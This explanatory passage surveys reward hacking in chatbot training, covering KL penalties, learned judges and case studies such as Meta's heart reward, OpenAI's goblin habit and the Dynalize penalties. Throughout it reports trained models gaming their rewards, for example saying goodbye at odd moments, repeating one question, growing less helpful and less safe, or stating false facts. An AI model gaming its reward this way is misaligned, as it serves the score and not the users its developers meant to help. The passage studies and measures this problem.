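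Adding the coverage reward made the chatbot more coherent according to human raters, although the coherence network scored it lower. On news, the network gave 0.845 to the version trained only on coherence and 0.604 to the version trained on both rewards. The same happened with research papers. Cai and colleagues think that too much weight on coherence makes the chatbot rephrase so freely that it misrepresents the text, and that coverage keeps it closer to the original wording.

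The advantage of combining the rewards is less certain than it looks in the table. On Wikipedia, the scores of 2.37 and 2.34 are too close to show which version is better. Two people rated each version on each text, and their ratings correlated at only 0.16, partly because they had asked different questions. The overall rating also started at 3 and lost a point for being uninformative and another for being incoherent, which gave an advantage to a chatbot trained for both. The number of gaps filled is firmer evidence because it measures what people could find out from the conversation, and coverage alone did best on that measure. The researchers also tried only one mixture of the two rewards, so a different balance might have worked better.

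When the conversation was about a research paper, the simulated student sometimes asked questions whose answers were not in the text, such as what the basic concepts of a field were, and the teacher replied with loosely related sentences from the abstract. Neither reward checked whether a statement was true. In one simulated conversation about farming in China, the version trained on both rewards told the student that the country's crops included chicken and fish.

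## What models learn when the reward stands in for good conversation

The teacher chatbot that counted chicken and fish among China's crops had two rewards, and neither covered truth. Every proxy leaves something out, and a general argument holds that enough training will expose the gap:

1. Among ordinary replies, those with a higher proxy score tend to be better.
2. Training makes replies with high scores more common, whatever the reason for the score.
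3. Some replies have a high score without the quality.
4. Enough training will therefore make those replies common.

A proxy is worth using only if the first premise holds. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) makes that premise part of its definition: a proxy must correlate with the true reward on the behaviour of a base policy, such as the model before reinforcement learning. The paper uses the term "reward hacking" only for policies whose true reward falls below the base policy's. This is stricter than the usual meaning, since a policy that merely stops improving doesn't count. A correlation among the base policy's replies gives little information about replies that the policy almost never produces, and training can make those replies common.

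The third premise needs more care, because random error in the score isn't enough to make replies worse. Suppose the score equals quality plus an independent error, and both follow normal distributions with the same spread. A reply that scores 2 points above average is then, on average, 1 point better. Selecting harder for the score still improves quality, but only half as fast as the score rises. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) derive this result in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Quality falls only if training reaches replies where a high score goes with low quality, such as a warm goodbye in the middle of a conversation.

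Gao and colleagues tested whether this happens, using a large reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on the large model's choices between many thousands of pairs of answers. They then trained policies on a small model's scores and checked the results with the large one. The large model's score rose at first and then fell, while the small model's score kept rising. When the small model had been trained on more comparisons, the large model's score rose further and fell less. Because the measure of true quality was still a model's score, the experiment doesn't show when people would have noticed a decline.

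### Limiting how far a policy drifts

The obvious objection to the fourth step is that developers can stop before training goes too far. To do so they need a measure of how far the policy has moved, and the usual one is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL:

KL = Σ π(y | x) log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

Here π is the trained policy, π_ref is the starting model, and the sum runs over all replies y to a message x. If the two models are identical, KL is zero. Suppose the starting model says goodbye in 1% of its replies to some message, the trained policy does so in 50%, and nothing else about the replies changes. KL is then 0.5 log 50 + 0.5 log(0.5/0.99), or about 1.6.

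A KL penalty subtracts a multiple of this from the reward, so training maximises

E[r] − β KL

where β sets the strength of the penalty. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes how programs often estimate it word by word, as β times the difference between the two models' log-probabilities for the word. A word whose probability has risen from 0.01 to 0.5 costs 3.9β.

The penalty helps because a reward model tends to be most accurate on replies like those it learned from, which often came from the starting model. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives this reason and adds that the penalty also limits how much the policy can learn. The best policy under the penalty multiplies the starting probability of each reply by e^(r/β), then rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose a bad reply starts with a probability of 1 in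 1,000 and earns one point more than every other reply. With β at 0.5, its probability rises to only 0.7%. With β at 0.1, it rises to 96%. An excellent reply with the same starting probability and reward would rise by the same amount, so a penalty strong enough to hold back the bad reply would also hold back the excellent one.

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the penalty as a "last-resort hedge", which limits the damage from a faulty proxy but doesn't repair the proxy. Some recent training for reasoning, where rules can check the answers, omits the penalty.

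Gao and colleagues found that the penalty worked much like stopping early. At any given KL, policies trained with and without it reached about the same score from the large model, although the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings. They also studied best-of-n sampling, in which a program generates n replies and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. There the large model's score followed

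R = d(a − bd), where d = √KL

and a and b depend on the reward model. If a is 1 and b is 0.2, the score peaks at a KL of 6.25, which corresponds to picking the best of about 1,400 replies. Past that point, a more thorough search gives worse results. The researchers settled on this formula using data for n up to 1,000, and it went on to predict the results up to 60,000.

Developers of a real chatbot can see this curve only by asking people to rate replies along the way. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) offers a rule for setting the limit in advance. In its model, the achievable improvement grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of human comparisons behind the reward model and K is the permitted KL. Raising K above about log M brings no gain and risks a decline. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million only doubles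 log M, so it doubles the limit on K and raises the achievable improvement by about 41%. The formula fitted experiments closely, but these too used a large reward model in place of people.

A KL limit can also fail if the reward's errors are occasionally enormous. Suppose one reply in a billion has a score that is 10,000 points too high. A policy that raises the frequency of such replies to one in a thousand gains 10 points of average reward at a KL of only 0.013, and its other replies need not improve. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this can happen when the errors have heavy tails, meaning that larger errors become rarer only slowly. With light-tailed errors, loosening the KL penalty leads to better policies. The reward models measured in the paper appeared to be light-tailed, so the problem is more a risk for other rewards than a known fault in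 existing ones.

Another way to reduce reward hacking is to use several rewards, in the hope that a reply that wrongly scores well on one will score poorly on another. This works only to the extent that the rewards make different mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues found in *Helping or Herding?* (2023) that averaging or otherwise combining several reward models reduced hacking but didn't end it, because all the models shared some errors. Rewards for different qualities, such as friendliness and brevity, might do better, and researchers have tested such combinations on chatbots that people then talked to.

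### Rewards based on people's reactions

Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019), in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, looked for signs of enjoyment in what people typed. They put more than 40 chatbots online and collected 14,232 pairs of a person's message and a chatbot's reply. Their reward combined seven measures with nearly equal weights:

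- positive emotion in the person's messages, as judged by a network trained to predict emojis
- a change from negative to positive emotion during the conversation
- the number of times the person typed "ha"
- the number of words the person wrote
- the length of the conversation
- similarity in meaning between the person's message and the reply
- questions from the chatbot, with half a point for a question word and half for a question mark

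The policy learned only from these stored conversations. This kept an untested chatbot away from the public, but it also meant that the policy got no feedback when it favored a new reply that people would dislike. Such training tends to overestimate the value of replies that are rare in the data. The researchers therefore added a KL penalty to keep the policy close to a model trained on ordinary conversations.

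Without the penalty, the policy always used the maximum of 30 tokens and asked a question in every turn, such as "where did you say to me?" With the penalty, it wrote mostly plausible English and became noticeably polite and cheerful. Ninety crowd workers chatted with the bots and rated them from 1 to 7 on five qualities. The ratings add up to 10.9 for the version without a penalty (the paper prints 11.91) and 14.0 to 14.7 for the versions with one.

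The penalty helped, but according to a footnote in the paper, the trained bots were rated no higher in quality than the model they had started from. They did draw more positive reactions. *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning*, a follow-up by the same group (Jaques, Shen and colleagues, 2020), shows this contrast clearly. The group collected about three times as much data, and 80 new raters talked with each bot for at least six turns. The last column combines the positive signals in people's messages, on a scale where 0 is average.

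| Model | Total rating (5 to 35) | Diversity (1 to 7) | Positive reactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 16.03 | 4.05 | −0.04 |
| Trained without a KL penalty | 8.70 | 1.15 | 0.01 |
| Trained with a KL penalty, first method | 12.18 | 2.65 | 0.10 |
| Trained with a KL penalty, second method | 11.30 | 2.30 | 0.25 |

The bot that drew the most positive reactions was rated almost five points below the starting model, a gap well outside the margins of error, which were under two points each. The argument predicts this pattern, and it appeared in conversations with real people even with a KL penalty in place. The result also meets the strict definition of reward hacking, because the bot's ratings fell below the starting model's.

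The largest difference was in diversity, with the trained bots repeating themselves more. The researchers suspect that the small data set led the bots to a narrow range of conversations that had gone well before. The penalty does little to prevent this repetition, because "i'm so excited to meet new people" is an ordinary sentence each time a bot produces it.

Jaques and colleagues also trained separate bots on single rewards. The bot rewarded for avoiding repetition got the highest total, 15.48, but this was statistically indistinguishable from the starting model's. Rewarding a bot for its own positive tone led to the lowest total, 12.05, even though that bot drew the most positive reactions of the eight bots. People may respond politely to constant cheerfulness without enjoying it.

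Explicit feedback was not an easy substitute. Users could vote on each reply but rarely did, and the bot trained on the votes received no more upvotes than the others. Some signals looked unpromising even before training. For instance, upvoted replies were no more likely than the rest to be specific or to come from long conversations. Checking candidate rewards against votes tests the first premise without training a bot, but the later premises concern replies that aren't yet in the data.

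### One reward for questions, two very different bots

In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Open-Domain Dialog*, Saleh, Jaques and colleagues (2019) had a chatbot talk to a fixed copy of itself. Each conversation opened with a line from Reddit, and each side then took three turns. They tried five rewards: positive sentiment, questions, low repetition, similarity to the other speaker's message, and low toxicity, which penalised insults and threats. They also compared REINFORCE, which adjusts the probabilities of individual words, with a method they call VHRL, which also adjusts a vector that the network draws before each reply and that shapes the whole reply.

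A hundred crowd workers chatted with the bots and rated quality, fluency, diversity and relevance to what they had typed, each from 1 to 7. The totals for bots trained on one reward were:

| Reward | REINFORCE | VHRL |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity | 12.10 | 11.14 |
| Positive sentiment | 12.43 | 12.28 |
| Low toxicity | 11.98 | 12.82 |
| Low repetition | 11.92 | 13.12 |
| Questions | 9.80 | 14.14 |

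(These printed totals are 1.2 to 1.6 points lower than the sums of the four ratings. Ranking the bots by the sums would swap the two trained on positive sentiment and leave every other position unchanged.)

The reward for questions produced the best bot when the policy was trained with VHRL and the worst when it was trained with REINFORCE. The REINFORCE policy soon learned to ask one question over and over, an extreme form of the tendency to ask questions seen with the ease-of-answering reward. It earned more reward than the VHRL policy, but people liked it far less. Saleh and colleagues treat chat length as a sign of engagement, but of the ten bots, people had the longest chats with this one, which they rated lowest. Those chats had an average length of 12.98, against 11.68 for the VHRL version.

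The same reward can therefore be harmless or very harmful, depending on how fully the policy exploits it. This is a reason to train lightly, but a developer can't tell from this in advance how much training is too much.

Saleh and colleagues concluded instead that a combination of partly conflicting rewards is harder to exploit. They trained each type of policy on all five rewards at once. REINFORCE reached a total rating of 13.84, so the combination did prevent the collapse into a single question. But the starting model scored 14.27, and only VHRL beat it, with 14.49. The paper gives no margins of error for these ratings, and a difference of 0.22 on a scale from 4 to 28 is probably too small to matter. The combination also made the REINFORCE bot more positive and less toxic, which people might want even with its slightly lower rating. In a separate count, training against toxicity cut the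 share of replies with a swear word from 1.5% to less than 0.5%.

Jaques and colleagues trained a bot without a penalty on a combination of seven rewards, but combining them didn't prevent the bot from exploiting one. It could earn that reward by itself, with a question mark, while the other six mostly depended on how people reacted, which was much harder to influence. A policy can exploit a combined reward through its easiest part unless doing so lowers another part.

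### Hearts and goodbyes at Meta

Meta tested a reaction-based reward on a far larger model with far more users. In its chat app, people can press on a reply to leave a heart. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, chose this signal partly because it correlated with users returning. New users who gave hearts to a ten-percentage-point larger share of the replies they got on their first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. The same difference in thumbs-ups went with 5% higher odds.

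Users give a heart to only about one reply in a thousand. The researchers gathered a million replies, a tenth of which had hearts, and trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to predict the chance of a heart from the reply and up to ten earlier turns. They checked the predictions against ten earlier versions of the chatbot that had not been trained to earn hearts. The average predicted score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts that users gave. This strongly supports the first premise.

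The policy was a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. All versions had rewards for helpfulness (weight 0.7) and safety (weight 0.3). Two versions also had a reward for the predicted chance of a heart (weight 0.1 or 0.3). In each round, the policy wrote four candidate replies and learned from the best one, under a KL penalty. Each version then answered at least a million messages from randomly assigned users.

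| | No heart reward | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe replies in safety tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Wrongly refused requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose from about 1,000 per million replies to 1,097 and 1,280. The first gain could be anywhere from about 1% to 19%. Helpfulness, as scored by a reward model trained on annotators' judgements, fell by 4% and 16%. Hearts caused part of the safety problem, because users seldom give them to refusals, even justified ones.

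The chatbot learned to say goodbye because people tend to leave a heart as they end a conversation. In the training data, a message with "bye" was twice as likely to get one as the average message. The end of a pleasant conversation brings about both the heart and the farewell, but the reward model only learned that they occur together, and a policy can produce the farewell at any time. In one example, a user greets the chatbot and it answers that it was nice chatting. In another, the version with the higher weight repeatedly says "bye" to a user typing gibberish. Both versions trained for hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions, whereas the 2016 policy learned to ask more when its reward depended on the next turn.

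Goodbyes can account for only a small part of the extra hearts. If each additional "bye" reply got hearts at twice the average rate, the rise in such replies from 0.72% to 2.8% would add about 2% more hearts, while the actual gain was 28%. Most of the gain more likely came from the chatbot's tone, which Han and colleagues found more cheerful, with more exclamation marks. The increase was largest in role-play, relationship support and casual chat, where a warmer tone may be a real improvement.

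It may also have a drawback that doesn't show up in the number of hearts. The heart model was poor at telling true replies from false ones. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI writing habits, describes an experiment in which researchers trained five models to sound warmer. The models' error rates on consequential tasks rose by 10 to 30 percentage points, although their scores on standard benchmarks held up. Meta's training was different, so these figures don't carry over, but its model could have the same problem even if it received more hearts.

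The KL penalty was unlikely to stop the goodbyes. Raising the share of replies with "bye" from 0.72% to 2.8% requires a KL of only about 0.017, while a single round of picking the best of four replies can produce a KL of up to 0.64. Any limit loose enough for useful learning would also let a short, common phrase become more frequent. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is already high, instead of adding the two together. They had chosen hearts because hearts were linked to users returning, but the metrics they list for the three versions don't include how many users came back.

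### Goblins at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (April 2026) describes a less predictable side effect. ChatGPT users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, whose instructions asked for a playful mentor who enjoys the strangeness of the world. Training included a reward for replies in this style, and that reward turned out to favour metaphors with goblins and gremlins.

OpenAI compared answers that used these creature words with answers to the same problems that didn't. The Nerdy reward scored the answers with creature words higher in 76.2% of the data sets OpenAI examined. OpenAI doesn't say how much higher, but even a small advantage, if consistent, could be enough to make the words more common.

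The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's replies but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", about 78 times as many mentions per reply as elsewhere. Its instructions invited whimsy, which explains some of the difference, but they can't explain why mentions also increased in replies without them. During training, mentions of goblins and gremlins rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt, although only the Nerdy replies received the reward.

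A single set of parameters produces all of a model's personalities, so an update that makes a word more likely in one can make it more likely in the others. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) finds that training a model on one trait also shifts many others. These shifts have a structure but are hard to predict. The best predictor of one model's behavior was the behavior of other models after the same training on the same data.

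OpenAI suspects that a feedback loop then made the habit stronger. Developers reuse a model's own answers as examples for later likelihood training, so the next model learns to imitate a word that the reward made common. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "goblin" appears in one reply per thousand and the reward triples this to three. If these replies make up a fifth of the next model's examples and the rest still have one per thousand, the next model starts at 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4 per thousand. The same reward, tripling the rate again, would raise it to 4.2. A KL penalty would not prevent this, because it measures drift from a starting model that already has the habit.

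Two observations fit this account. OpenAI found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin" in the data for GPT-5.5's likelihood training, and GPT-5.5 mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had a Nerdy option. But OpenAI doesn't report training a model without the reward or without the reused examples, so we don't know how much each contributed.

OpenAI withdrew the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool, to avoid mentioning such creatures unless they were relevant. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026) reports that people found the instruction and were joking about it before OpenAI published its explanation.

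### How people noticed

| Case | What the reward measured | What the developers wanted | Where the two parted | What gave it away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaques and colleagues | Mostly signs of enjoyment in people's messages | A good conversation | Reactions improved while ratings fell | Ratings after live chats |
| Saleh and colleagues, questions | A question word and a question mark | Active listening | One question, repeated | The replies, and low ratings |
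| Meta | The predicted chance of a heart | Satisfied users | Goodbyes and fewer follow-up questions | Staff reading replies from each version |
| OpenAI | Fit with a nerdy style | A playful, knowledgeable mentor | Creature words, even in other personalities | Complaints from users and a researcher's hunch |

Some of these faults matter much more than others. A goblin in a metaphor is harmless, but a chatbot that says goodbye to someone who has just arrived fails at its job. In each case the faulty replies scored well, so the scores did not reveal the problem. Likewise, neither the repetition penalty nor the test for ending a conversation caught the name-and-age loop of 2016, though it is obvious to anyone who reads it.

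A model's habit is easy to count once someone has noticed it, but noticing it is harder. Some developers now respond to a newly noticed habit by adding a penalty while training is still under way. OpenAI first checked for verbal tics after complaints that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar, and it checked for "goblin" only because a safety researcher had seen the word a few times and asked for it to be included. Use of the word had risen 175% since the model's launch, but the company still didn't find the level alarming.

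Counting how often an expression appears also can't distinguish a habit from a sensible choice of words. Wu and colleagues define a verbal tic as a recurring expression that has little to do with what the moment requires, so identifying one requires context as well as frequency. When OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's training data for mentions of more creatures, it added raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons to the list of tics, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

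## Learned judges of conversation, and penalties written during training

A hand-written reward covers only what its designers thought of. Researchers have tried to learn the reward from examples of good and bad conversation instead. They hoped a trained judge would also respond to qualities nobody can put into a formula. Early judges were easy to fool. Current ones are far better, but chatbots still learn to exploit them, and some developers now add written rules back while training is under way.

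### Passing for human

In *Adversarial Learning for Neural Dialogue Generation*, Li, Monroe and colleagues (2017) trained a second network, the discriminator, to estimate, given a conversation, the probability that a person wrote the last reply. They used that probability as the policy's reward. They updated the discriminator five times for every update of the policy, so it kept learning to recognise the policy's latest replies. This method, adversarial training, had already worked well for generating images.

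The researchers also scored unfinished replies, so that every word of a bad reply would not be blamed equally. The policy completed each unfinished reply five times at random, and the reward at that point was the discriminator's average probability for the five completions. Suppose the policy answers "What's your name?" with "I don't know". If the average is 0.4 after "I" and 0.1 after "I don't", most of the blame falls on "don't". The method is slow because a 20-word reply needs 100 completions.

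Training was also unstable. After a bad batch, the discriminator could recognise nearly all of the policy's replies as machine-written, so they received almost no reward. The low rewards marked those replies as bad but gave the policy no example of a good one, and training broke down within hours. Li and colleagues fixed this by following each reward update with an ordinary likelihood update on a human reply.

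Crowd workers preferred the new policy's single replies in 62% of comparisons with the older mutual-information model, and the older model's in 18%. For whole conversations, the figures were 72% and 10%. The 2016 policy, with its three hand-written rewards, had done about as well on whole conversations but led by only four percentage points on single replies. Li and colleagues conclude that the learned reward is more general. That is plausible, but nobody compared the two policies directly, and the 2017 system also differed in other ways.

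Some of those differences were hand-written rules. The researchers removed very short replies from the training data, gave less weight to replies made up of common words, and penalised the model for repeating content words. They say this penalty dramatically reduced replies such as "no. no. no. no. no."

The discriminator also judged random replies to be human more often than the trained policy's replies. The policy's replies passed in only 9.8% of tests, while those of a model that drew its words at random, and had not been trained with rewards, passed in 37.2%. One of the random model's replies began "objects pick objects up objects objects". Randomness made the replies look less like a machine's without making them sensible. Li and colleagues therefore added a second test, which measured how easily a classifier could distinguish a model's replies from random human lines. The classifier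 succeeded 95% of the time with the trained policy's replies and 68% of the time with the random model's.

### Predicting people's ratings

A reply can pass as human and still be a poor reply, so another approach is to predict what people think of it. Lowe, Noseworthy and colleagues (2017), in *Towards an Automatic Turing Test*, collected ratings from 1 to 5 for 4,104 replies to Twitter conversations. They used them to train a network called ADEM (automatic dialogue evaluation model), which computes

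score = (c · My + h · Ny − α) / β

Here c, h and y are vectors for the conversation, a human reference answer and the reply. M and N are grids of numbers that training adjusts, and α and β keep the scores roughly between 1 and 5. A reply scores well if M and N map its vector close to those of the conversation and the reference.

On 616 new replies, ADEM's scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.43 with the ratings, compared with 0.05 for BLEU-2. A version that didn't use the reference still reached 0.37, which suggests that a judge can work without one. For replies from a system missing from the judge's training data, the correlation averaged only 0.15. This is a serious problem for a reward, because training keeps changing the policy into a system that wasn't in the judge's data.

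Lowe and colleagues also warn that people often rate generic replies highly because such replies fit many conversations, and that a model trained on the ratings will do the same. In one example, someone asks whether the oysters were worth the wait. People gave "they were!" a 5 and "i'm not sure. i just don't know what to do with it." a 3. ADEM scored them 3.1 and 3.4.

In *Re-evaluating ADEM*, Sai, Das Gupta and colleagues (2019) tested the network on Twitter replies that people had rated 4 or higher on average. ADEM's average score for them was 2.75, and most scores were within about a third of a point of that. The scores stay near the middle of the scale partly because ADEM was trained to minimize squared error. If people are equally likely to rate a reply 1 or 5, a prediction of 3 always has a squared error of 4, while a prediction of 5 has a squared error of 0 or 16, which averages 8.

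The researchers then altered the replies:

| Reply | Average ADEM score | How often it beat the real reply |
|---|---|---|
| The real reply | 2.75 | – |
| The same words in reverse order | 2.75 | 49% |
| "fantastic! how are you?" | 3.18 | 87% |

Finally, they searched a collection of 470,000 tweets for the reply ADEM scored highest in each conversation. These replies had an average ADEM score of 3.93, but people gave a sample of the top-scoring replies an average of only 1.9. ADEM's scores agreed with people's ratings on ordinary replies, but not on replies found by searching for high scores.

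### Learning from comparisons

Most reward models now learn from comparisons instead of ratings, because two people who agree about which reply is better may still use a five-point scale differently. The standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(y⁺ is preferred to y⁻) = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the conversation, y⁺ is the reply a person chose, y⁻ is the other reply, and r is the reward model's score. Training lowers −log P over many such pairs. If the chosen reply scores 2.0 and the other 0.5, P is 0.82 and the loss is 0.20. If the scores were swapped, P would be 0.18 and the loss 1.70, so training would more strongly raise the chosen reply's score relative to the other's. When people split 60/40 over a pair, the average loss is lowest when the more popular reply scores about 0.41 higher.

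Only the gaps between scores matter, so adding 10 to every score changes neither the probabilities nor group-relative training. The scores show which reply people would probably choose, but a high score doesn't mean the reply is good in any absolute sense.

Comparisons of single replies also can't show whether a phrase is overused. If people slightly prefer a friendly opening in each comparison, the reward model will learn that preference, and a policy trained with it can then use the opening in every reply.

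### How well language models judge conversation

An LLM judge scores replies against written criteria, such as whether a reply asks more than one question. Anyone can read and change these criteria, so the method is closely similar to hand-written rewards, but it measures replies much better. Its success depends on how well the judge's scores match people's, and evidence from 2025 and 2026 shows that this match varies enormously with what the judge is asked to assess.

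Agreement is highest when the criteria are specific. In *Audio MultiChallenge* (2025), people and language models checked replies from voice assistants against criteria written for each conversation. Cohen's kappa was between 0.77 and 0.87.

Learned judges can also do well on empathy. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025), three experts annotated 200 conversations in which one person shares a problem and another offers support. The median kappa was 0.58 between experts and 0.60 between the experts and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The comparison slightly favours Gemini, because its ratings were compared with the median of the experts' ratings, which is steadier than any one expert's. Gemini was still more reliable than crowd workers. The experts agreed well on visible behaviour, such as encouraging the other person to say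 more (0.69), but poorly on whether a reply conveyed an understanding of someone's experience (0.29).

*StoryMI* (2026), a study of generated therapy conversations, found weaker agreement with human ratings. Correlations were 0.33 for how deeply a conversation explored a problem, 0.36 for whether it made progress, and close to zero for coherence, naturalness and empathy. In *Who Is Your Ideal Companion?* (2026), a study of companion chatbots, language models rated one set of conversations 4.93 for engagement, while people rated it 4.14. Scores this close to the maximum leave little room to distinguish a good conversation from an excellent one.

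Judges have the most trouble matching the opinions of the people who took part in the conversation. *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (Züfle, Schmidtová and colleagues, 2026) used recordings of 1,636 conversations between strangers, who had reported afterwards how well they thought the conversation went. The best judge's scores had a correlation of only 0.32 with these reports. On ordinary pairs of conversations, every judge picked the more successful one less than 70% of the time, while always picking the longer one was right 61% of the time. Two of the judges chose the conversation shown first in about 90% of comparisons. All the judges were fairly small open models, so stronger ones might do better.

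Small models also did poorly in a 2025 competition in which students chatted with six chatbots and rated them on ten qualities (Mendonça, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *Overview of Dialog System Evaluation Track*). The best entry, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that the organisers had set up as a baseline, had an average correlation of 0.17 with the students' ratings. That average ignores minus signs, and with them included it falls to 0.12. The model's correlation was highest for repetition (0.39), which a simple count can also detect, and close to zero for empathy (0.06). Every automatic judge also favoured the Mistral chatbot, which the students ranked much lower. Averaging the judges' scores to make a reward would not remove an error they all share.

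Conversation is hard to judge partly because users want different things. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses 6,474 replies that 90 people rated during their own conversations in Chinese about trips, recipes, gifts and learning plans. General-purpose judges had Spearman correlations of 0.11 to 0.16 with the ratings. A judge with notes on each user's past ratings and preferences reached 0.37. But a much simpler method, which reused the user's rating from a similar past turn, reached 0.35, so much of the gain may come from knowing who rates generously.

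Even perfect agreement with people might not be enough. In *GAUGE* (2026), two of the strongest language models predicted outside annotators' satisfaction with 150 customer-service-style conversations almost exactly as well as the annotators predicted each other's, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.83. Yet 57.5% of the conversations that satisfied the annotators had failed at the user's task, nearly the same as the 57.3% failure rate across all the conversations. A chatbot trained on either model's judgments would learn to satisfy observers whether or not it completed the task.

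Sometimes there is no agreed human judgement to learn. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three psychiatrists rated chatbots' replies about mental health using the same calibrated criteria. They disagreed most on the items that mattered most for safety, and on one factor their agreement was worse than chance.

*MindEval* (Pombal, D'Eon and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for counselling chatbots built at Sword Health, a health company. A language model plays a patient with a detailed life story, the chatbot replies as a counsellor, and another language model, the judge, scores the whole conversation from 1 to 6 on five criteria. Four psychologists also scored conversations from three chatbots. When two chatbots talked with the same patient, the judge and a psychologist agreed on which did better 56% to 77% of the time, depending on the psychologist. Pairs of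 psychologists agreed 53% to 76% of the time. The judge is therefore about as good as another psychologist, but any single comparison could easily be wrong.

### Dynalize: writing penalties as the habits appear

Researchers at the same company used this benchmark to test a reward that changes during training. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, accept that a policy will exploit a reward model and try to catch it in the act. Their method, Dynalize, works as follows:

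1. At each training step, the policy writes 16 replies to each of 32 prompts, and the reward model scores them.
2. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 of these replies, two from each of 16 prompts, along with their scores. It looks for a habit that makes replies worse but appears in the ones the reward model scores highly.
3. If it finds the habit in replies to at least two prompts, it writes a short description. A further check discards the description if an existing penalty already covers the habit.
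4. A smaller, faster language model checks every new reply against all the active penalties.
5. The program removes a penalty once the policy's replies stop triggering it.

The reward for a reply y to a prompt x is then

r(x, y) = r_RM(x, y) − 0.5 × (number of active penalties that y triggers)

where r_RM is the reward model's score. Suppose one reply scores 1.4 but opens with filler and asks three questions at once, while a plainer reply scores 0.9. With a penalty for each habit, the first reply's reward falls to 0.4 and training favours the plainer one. In Bradley–Terry terms, half a point is the gap between two replies when people prefer one of them 62% of the time, so one penalty can overrule a mild preference but not a strong one.

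The researchers trained a 35-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 for 200 steps on two tasks. For counselling, they used 10,000 samples of real conversations and a reward model based on psychologists' preferences. For short stories, they used public prompts and a public reward model. The outside benchmarks were MindEval for counselling and a creative writing test, scored from 0 to 100, for stories. In the table, "end" is the average over steps 150 to 200.

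| Training | Benchmark, best | Benchmark, end | Reward model's score, end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling, reward model only | 3.69 | 3.39 | 1.00 |
| Counselling, with penalties | 3.92 | 3.84 | 0.92 |
| Stories, reward model only | 58.9 | 56.0 | 12.19 |
| Stories, with penalties | 62.1 | 60.8 | 10.93 |

Without penalties, the reward model's score kept rising while the benchmark score rose and then fell, the same pattern that Gao and colleagues had found with simulated preferences. With penalties, most of the improvement lasted. A developer could also avoid the decline by stopping training early, so the fairest comparison is between the best scores with and without penalties. In counselling, the penalties raised the best score by 0.23 points, about half of the 0.45-point difference at the end of training.

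### What the policy had learned

Without penalties, the share of counselling replies that opened with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. Replies also asked several questions at once, offered menus of options and explained the science behind simple exercises. By the end of training, over 90% of replies showed at least one of the habits that Dynalize had identified, and the average reply showed more than four, compared with below two when penalties were used.

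In one conversation, a patient says their wife made them smile because they met after her dentist's appointment and had ice cream. The policy trained without penalties misreads the story, asking what she was like "on that first date", and then offers to talk about something else. The policy trained with penalties asks whether the ice cream place was special or just a spontaneous choice.

By the end of training without penalties, the stories had converged on one theme, and almost all of them contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. One of the penalties written for this task applies to stories that raise the stakes to a cosmic scale for no good reason. Repetitive habits also spread to the policy's private reasoning, which the reward model never scored. The share of reasoning that named the Reddit forum the prompts came from rose from 1% to 59%.

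The penalties are easy to read, which makes their faults easy to see. Despite the check for duplicates, five of the 20 counselling penalties concern explaining why a technique works or a symptom matters. A reply that does this could trigger several of them and lose half a point for each. Other penalties cover cautious phrasing and restating what the patient said. Both can be good practice in moderation, but the judge marks one reply at a time, so it penalises every instance.

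### Two attempts to do without the penalties

Perhaps the policy overused "Okay" because the reward model was given only one new reply at a time. Baldo and colleagues therefore tried multi-turn training, in which the policy wrote up to four replies to a simulated patient and its reward was the average of their scores. The reward model's input now included the policy's earlier replies, so it might have given a repeated opening a lower score. The benchmark score still rose and then fell while the reward rose. The policy again stacked questions and offered menus of options, and penalties again kept the benchmark score high.

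The other obvious remedy is to correct the reward model. The researchers made about 15,000 new pairs from replies written during training. In each pair, the preferred reply scored well and triggered no penalty, while the rejected one triggered at least one. They added these pairs to the original 30,000 or so examples and trained a new reward model. It was 78.6% accurate on test comparisons, compared with 78.5% for the original, and a new policy also exploited it.

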